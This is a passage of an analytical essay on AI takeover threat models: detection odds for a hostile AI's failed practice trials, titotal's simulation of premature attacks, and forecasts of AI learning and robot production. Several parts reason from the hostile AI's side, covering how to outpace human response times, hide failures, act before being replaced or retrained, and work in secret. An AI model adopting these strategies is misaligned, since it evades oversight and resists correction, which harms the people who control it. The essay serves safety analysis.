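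Permitted work may not cover the hardest parts of a takeover either, such as holding on to power while people try to remove the AI, which nobody asks an AI to practise. Skills from other work would help, but the car plant's new variants and GPT-5's recipes for other proteins suggest that some problems appear only when someone tries the new task. An AI would have to learn to handle those problems without permission, or find a permitted task that is similar enough.

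How much the records help depends on how soon someone reads them. Anthropic took about seven months to find the January incident. If a hostile AI ran its 50 trials one at a time and the first left a similar record, people would find that record after the same delay with almost five months of trials still to go. If the AI ran ten at a time, it would finish about six months before people found the record.

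## Models and forecasts: how much time and warning there would be

How much warning people get depends on how many trials a hostile AI needs, how long the trials take and how quickly people respond. A simple model shows how these factors interact, but nobody has measured any of them for a takeover attempt.

### Failures, batches and response times

Suppose an AI has to get through $k$ failed trials before its plan works, and people have a probability $p$ of recognising each failure as part of a hostile effort. If the failures are independent, the chance that people recognise at least one follows the same formula as for the 50 one-week trials earlier:

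$$1 - (1 - p)^k.$$

With 20 failures and a 5% chance of recognising each, the chance that at least one is recognised is 64%. A better reasoner that failed only five times would face a 23% chance. An AI that failed 20 times but hid well enough to cut $p$ to 1% would face an 18% chance. So failing a quarter as often lowers the risk about as much as making each failure a fifth as likely to be recognised. These inputs are illustrative.

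People also need time to act. Suppose each trial takes two weeks, the AI runs all 20 one after another, and people need 12 weeks to stop the effort after recognising it. The AI finishes after 40 weeks, so people have to recognise one of the first 14 failures, which has a 51% chance. If the AI instead runs four batches of five, it finishes in eight weeks. Even if people recognise a failure in the first batch, they are only halfway through their response when the AI finishes.

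Batches also tend to raise the number of trials needed, and the last row of the table supposes that they double it.

| How the AI runs its trials | Total time | People recognise a failure | In time, if the response takes 12 weeks | In time, if it takes 4 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 trials, one at a time | 40 weeks | 64% | 51% | 60% |
| 20 trials, five at a time | 8 weeks | 64% | 0% | 40% |
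| 40 trials, five at a time | 16 weeks | 87% | 40% | 79% |

A faster response helps a great deal against an AI that runs its trials in batches, but only slightly against one that works slowly. The AI's choice between the two also depends on how many extra trials batching would require. If batching took 40 trials instead of 20, people would have almost as good a chance of stopping the AI as if it had worked one trial at a time.

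The model counts response time from the end of a trial. If people took seven months to find the evidence, as Anthropic did with its January break-in, a 12-week response would come too late even if the evidence came from the first of the 20 trials.

The formula also assumes that each failure has an independent chance of being detected. If monitoring is instead equally likely to catch 10% of failures or none, the average chance per failure is still 5%, but the chance of catching at least one of 20 falls from 64% to 44%. Something like this happened in Kameido, where officials had no reason to test for a weapon and probably still wouldn't have had one after a second bad smell.

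### The most overconfident AI goes first

People might also get a warning from an AI that stops practising and attacks too early. In *The Leeroy Jenkins principle*, titotal (2024) argues that this is likely if many AIs are hostile. The title refers to a video-game player who charges into a fight before his team is ready.

titotal simulated 1,000 hostile AIs, all preparing in secret. Each estimates how many years it needs to reach a chosen chance of winning, such as 80%, and attacks when that time is up. The right answer is 10 years. The estimates average 10 years with a standard deviation of 2, so about two-thirds of them fall between 8 and 12. But the AI with the lowest estimate attacks first, and over many runs the first attack most often came after about 3.8 years.

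With only 10 AIs, the most likely time rose to 7.5 years, and the first attacker was still almost never ready. With three AIs, there was a reasonable chance that the first attacker was ready. Each AI has a 50% chance of waiting long enough, so all three wait long enough one time in eight.

In another version, developers release better AIs over five years. The preparation time an AI actually needs falls from 10 years to one, and the standard deviation of the AIs' estimates of that time falls from three years to one. Across 10,000 runs, the median first attack came after 1.7 years, from an AI that had underestimated the time it needed by more than seven years.

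titotal also found a case that the AIs win. Developers release them over 50 years, the preparation they need falls from 100 years to one, and even the early AIs make fairly small errors. The early AIs are then still preparing when much better ones arrive and attack successfully. When titotal cut the starting figure from 100 years to 70, the first attack was premature again. So the result depends on how capabilities improve, which nobody can predict 50 years ahead.

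The simulation models only when attacks happen, not whether a premature one would fail. An AI that attacked after 3.8 years of a 10-year preparation would probably lose, but one that attacked after nine years might have almost as good a chance of winning as it wanted. A very weak attack might also reassure people. titotal thinks a series of increasingly strong attacks would be impossible to ignore, though the break-ins of 2026 suggest that people can get used to a series of incidents.

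The weakest assumption is that the AIs make independent mistakes. Copies of one model that had seen the same evidence would tend to make the same mistake. If all 1,000 estimates were identical, the first attack would be premature only half the time, instead of practically always.

Different models also make similar mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model on 568 questions. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 usually found among human forecasters. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more accurate models have more correlated errors, even when they come from different companies. If that continues, a group of better AIs will be less likely to include an unusually foolish one.

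A correlation of 0.77 would weaken titotal's result but not overturn it. With 1,000 AIs, the first attack would come after an average of about seven years instead of three and a half, and it would be premature 96% of the time. With 10 AIs, it would be premature 79% of the time. These figures assume that AIs would judge their own chances of takeover much as those three models judged ordinary forecasting questions, which may not be true.

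Copies can also disagree when they have seen different things. When Anthropic reran its cybersecurity incidents, fresh copies of a model often recognised a real target that the original had explained away. Thousands of copies doing different jobs might therefore include a few that are ready to attack much sooner than the rest.

titotal points out that an AI couldn't learn many of the things it needs to know without extensive experiments, which could expose it. An AI that avoids this practice has fewer failures for people to notice, but it is also less able to judge when it is ready. If practice halved the standard deviation to one year, the first of 1,000 independent attacks would most likely come after about seven years instead of 3.8.

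### Whether an AI can afford to wait

An AI that knows it isn't ready might still attack, because waiting is risky. Further training could change its goals, and its developer could replace it with a newer model. People could discover its plans, or an AI with different aims could take power first.

Suppose an AI would have a 10% chance of success if it acted now, 50% after a year of practice, 80% after two years and 90% after three. The table shows each of these chances multiplied by the chance that the AI still has the opportunity to act.

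| Time the AI waits | Chance of success if it can still act | Overall chance, losing the opportunity at 20% a year | At 60% a year | At 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 1 year | 50% | 40% | 20% | 5% |
| 2 years | 80% | 51% | 13% | 1% |
| 3 years | 90% | 46% | 6% | 0.1% |

At 20% a year, the AI does best to practise for two years. At 60% it should stop after one year, and at 90% it should attack at once, even though it will probably fail. Developers who replace or retrain their models often could therefore provoke weak early attacks, which would be dangerous but less so than well-prepared later ones.

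These numbers leave out what the AI gets if it never attacks. An AI that could get most of what it wants by bargaining or doing useful work has less reason to gamble on a 10% chance. Replacement also matters less to an AI that expects its successor to have similar goals. But titotal notes that some AIs might accept terrible odds, because even a tiny chance of enormous power could seem worth the risk.

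*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) compares an AI's risk of shutdown with what it would lose by confronting people. The paper assumes that a confrontation always succeeds, so the AI has no reason to practise. The model may be reasonable for a vastly superior AI, but it can't be used to estimate how long a weaker one would wait.

People who worry about takeover often say that developers must get alignment right on the "first critical try", because they wouldn't survive a failure and so couldn't learn from it. In *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith places this try at the point when an AI, or a group of AIs, could first take over if it tried. Until then, developers can learn from smaller failures, including takeover attempts that they catch. Carlsmith adds that people sometimes succeed at something complicated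 on the first try, as with the Moon landing, by practising where less is at stake.

A hostile AI would have much the same problem. Its attack is a critical try if failure means people delete it, so it would want to practise where less is at stake. Permitted work might give it that practice. But it would have to be careful about whom it asked for help, whereas developers trying to make an AI safe can discuss their failures openly and get help.

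Carlsmith also considers AIs that seek power without coordinating. If a second AI escapes six months after the first, people may have regained control by then, but they may not have if the escapes are only days apart. The 12-week response in the earlier example would be fast enough for the six-month gap but not for a gap of days. Both Carlsmith and titotal warn that one attack could set off others, since the remaining AIs would expect tighter security afterwards. An overconfident AI's attack could therefore warn people but also leave them very little time to respond.

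In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), Carlsmith wrote that early warnings are preferable because the systems involved are easier to control and people have longer to understand what went wrong. He also saw reasons to expect fewer warnings as AIs become better at strategy, whether or not developers have made them safer. A period without warnings could therefore mean either that alignment had improved or that the AIs had become better at judging when to act.

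### How quickly AI could learn other people's jobs

The model's most important unknown is how much practice the AI needs. Forecasters have mostly approached this indirectly, by asking how soon AI could do the work people do now.

Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) considers whether a shortage of real-world data would hold AI back. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, expects a "software intelligence explosion", in which AIs improve AI software faster and faster inside data centres. These AIs would know little about most jobs at first, but they could invent a learning algorithm that needs no more experience than a person does and use it to learn each job.

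Forethought's argument depends on the difference between a trained AI and the method that trained it. An AI trained on chess plays Go badly, but the AlphaZero method works for both games. Human learning evolved among hunters but also works for physics. Developers could test new learning algorithms on many kinds of digital work and some physical work, then keep the one that transferred best. The best models already learn unfamiliar computer games in fewer moves than ordinary people. This fits the forecast, but those games have short, fixed rules.

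The AIs would still need examples of each job. Forethought calculates that if 1,000 people in a job recorded their screens and wore head cameras, four months would provide about 300 years of experience:

$$1000 \times \frac{4}{12} \approx 333 \text{ years}.$$

Recordings like these could capture much of what people never write down. A camera on an experienced machinist would show the thick bar and the single deep pass that Karvonen described. It wouldn't show how hard the machinist pressed, or what to do about a problem that none of the 1,000 people had faced. For a skill that only one person has, Forethought expects the AI to follow that person around like an apprentice, which would take longer.

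The estimate assumes that "the whole world worked together", but many companies refuse to share the data that gives them an advantage. Forethought thinks AI companies could pay the owners more than the data is worth to them, or train an AI for one company and bar its competitors from using it. Employees might still resist being replaced. Allowing for all this, Forethought guesses that AI would learn to automate most work in competitive industries within a year of the software intelligence explosion.

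Learning could also slow the explosion itself. Today's AIs understand current techniques partly because people have written millions of posts and programs about them. When an AI invents a new technique, no such material exists, so the AI's successors may understand the technique less well. Forethought compares this to a tax on AI developers that would last until their learning methods improved. Forethought would be surprised if such problems more than doubled the length of the explosion.

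For a takeover, Forethought's one-year figure is more useful as an estimate of how quickly an AI could learn what people already know. The AI couldn't learn to take over the world by watching 1,000 people do it. It could learn many of the component skills from recordings, but it would have to find out for itself how they worked together and how people reacted.

### How quickly robots could multiply

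Knowing how to do physical work is of limited use without machines to do it. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* describes three stages of growth, in which AIs first direct human workers, then robot factories build more robot factories, and eventually very small machines copy themselves. Forethought thinks physical labour could double in days or weeks in the last stage, but that stage relies on a technology that doesn't exist.

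For the second stage, Forethought estimates that robots could double in number in about a year. Each year, US factories produce goods worth about half as much as their buildings and equipment. If all those goods were new factory buildings and equipment, the total would double in about two years. Forethought shortens this to about a year because automated factories could run day and night and AIs might manage them better.

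Experience would then speed up growth, since under Wright's law robots get cheaper as more of them are built. If an AI learned ten times as much from each robot as people do, it would reach a given cost with a tenth as many robots. That would save a little over three doublings, or about three years at one doubling a year, but the factories would still take time to build.

Damon Binder, a researcher at the funder Coefficient Giving, reached a similar figure through a more detailed calculation. In the first part of a LessWrong series, *The AI Industrial Explosion*, he used US government tables of what each industry buys from every other. He added the equipment each industry needs and how fast it wears out, then calculated how quickly a fully automated economy could copy itself. After allowing for the cost of robots and computers, harder mining, a move away from fossil fuels and construction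 delays, he estimated that output could double in 9 to 14 months. If people consumed part of the output in the usual way, doubling would take 14 to 26 months.

The first doubling would take longer, because today's economy makes many consumer goods and few of the machines that make other machines. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) estimates that electricity generation would take about four years to double and another two to double again. Robot production would reach tens of millions within a few years.

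Binder calls his assumptions conservative because he keeps production methods as they were in 2017, but they are generous in starting with AIs that can already do every necessary job. The calculation therefore leaves out failed trials and setbacks such as a third variant of a car having twice as many defects as the others. It also assumes that investors are free to build and buy whatever pays best. Binder allows for human help with tasks that are hard to automate. If people had to do one task in 20, he writes, production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers.

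Denain and Rivière (2026) offer a useful check in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* because they start from real factories run by people. Manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025, and output was doubling every six months, though from a tiny base. Building a new factory takes six to nine months in China if money is not a constraint, and usually two years or more elsewhere. If robots suddenly became very useful at the end of 2027, they think manufacturers could clearly reach 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million.

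The tightest limit Denain and Rivière found was the supply of precision reducers, the gears that let a small motor move a heavy limb. Existing suppliers make enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year. An AI couldn't get past that limit with better plans alone, since somebody would have to build more gear factories. The forecast leaves out robots that help to build robots, so it may be too slow after the first few years.

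None of these forecasts includes the number of trials a takeover would need. Denain and Ho (2026), in *The missing half of AI futurism debates*, argue that people have thought hard about how capable AIs might become but have rarely worked out how difficult particular technologies are. They propose detailed engineering studies that vary the number, skill and speed of the AIs. Such a study could provide an estimate of $k$ in the detection model for a specific plan.

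### How many people the AI would still need

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, uses the term "self-sufficient AI" for AIs and machines that could maintain themselves and multiply if every person died. They would have to run and repair power stations, mines and chip factories. In January 2026 Cotra wrote in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence that self-sufficient AI might exist within five years and more likely than not would within ten. She stressed that AIs could take over before then, while people still did important physical work for them.

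The journalist Timothy B. Lee expects AI self-sufficiency to take much longer. In a debate with Cotra, he gave a median of 50 years and put the chance of it happening within 20 years below 10% (Cotra and Lee, in *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*). He imagined everyone in the chip industry vanishing and leaving the machines and textbooks behind. He thought the rest of humanity might need decades to restart production, because thousands of specialists know which settings keep a particular machine working.

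Cotra replied that companies would already have trained AIs on such work because it is profitable. An AI that met an unfamiliar problem could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error. Both expect practice to matter, but they disagree about how much of it will have happened before an AI has to manage alone, and how quickly the AI could do the rest.

Cotra and Lee also disagree about how many people an AI would need if it could direct them through cameras and earpieces. Cotra thought a few thousand might be enough to support millions of robots. Lee guessed tens of millions, because mines, forests and cable networks are spread across the world and each has some tasks that robots can't do. An AI might be able to hide the purpose of its work from a few thousand people, but tens of millions would almost certainly notice that an AI was running the economy. They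 might not regard that as hostile, however.

### If the AI has to work in secret

The fast forecasts all assume that people will supply recordings, sell data, build factories and invest in robots because they expect to benefit. An AI that had to hide its work would lose much of that help.

Suppose an AI working in secret could persuade only five people in a trade to wear cameras. Collecting 333 years of experience would then take 67 years instead of four months. But if the AI learned as efficiently as an apprentice who needs five years, the same five people could provide enough experience in one year. Sample efficiency therefore matters much more to an AI working in secret than to one with the world's cooperation.

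Starting small also delays growth. If robots double once a year, a hidden group of 100 would take about 13 years to reach a million, while a public industry that began with 100,000 would take just over three. The hidden group would probably also double more slowly, because it couldn't buy from every supplier or build wherever it liked. And it wouldn't stay hidden for long. Denain and Rivière calculate that making 10 million humanoids a year would take around 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas.

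A hostile AI might therefore do better to let people build the robots and take control of them later. But it would have to remain able to act until enough of the work was done. If it had a 20% risk each year of losing that ability, it would have only a 41% chance of still having it after waiting four years for Binder's first doubling. Its odds would be better if each new model inherited its aims, because the plan could then continue after its developer replaced it.
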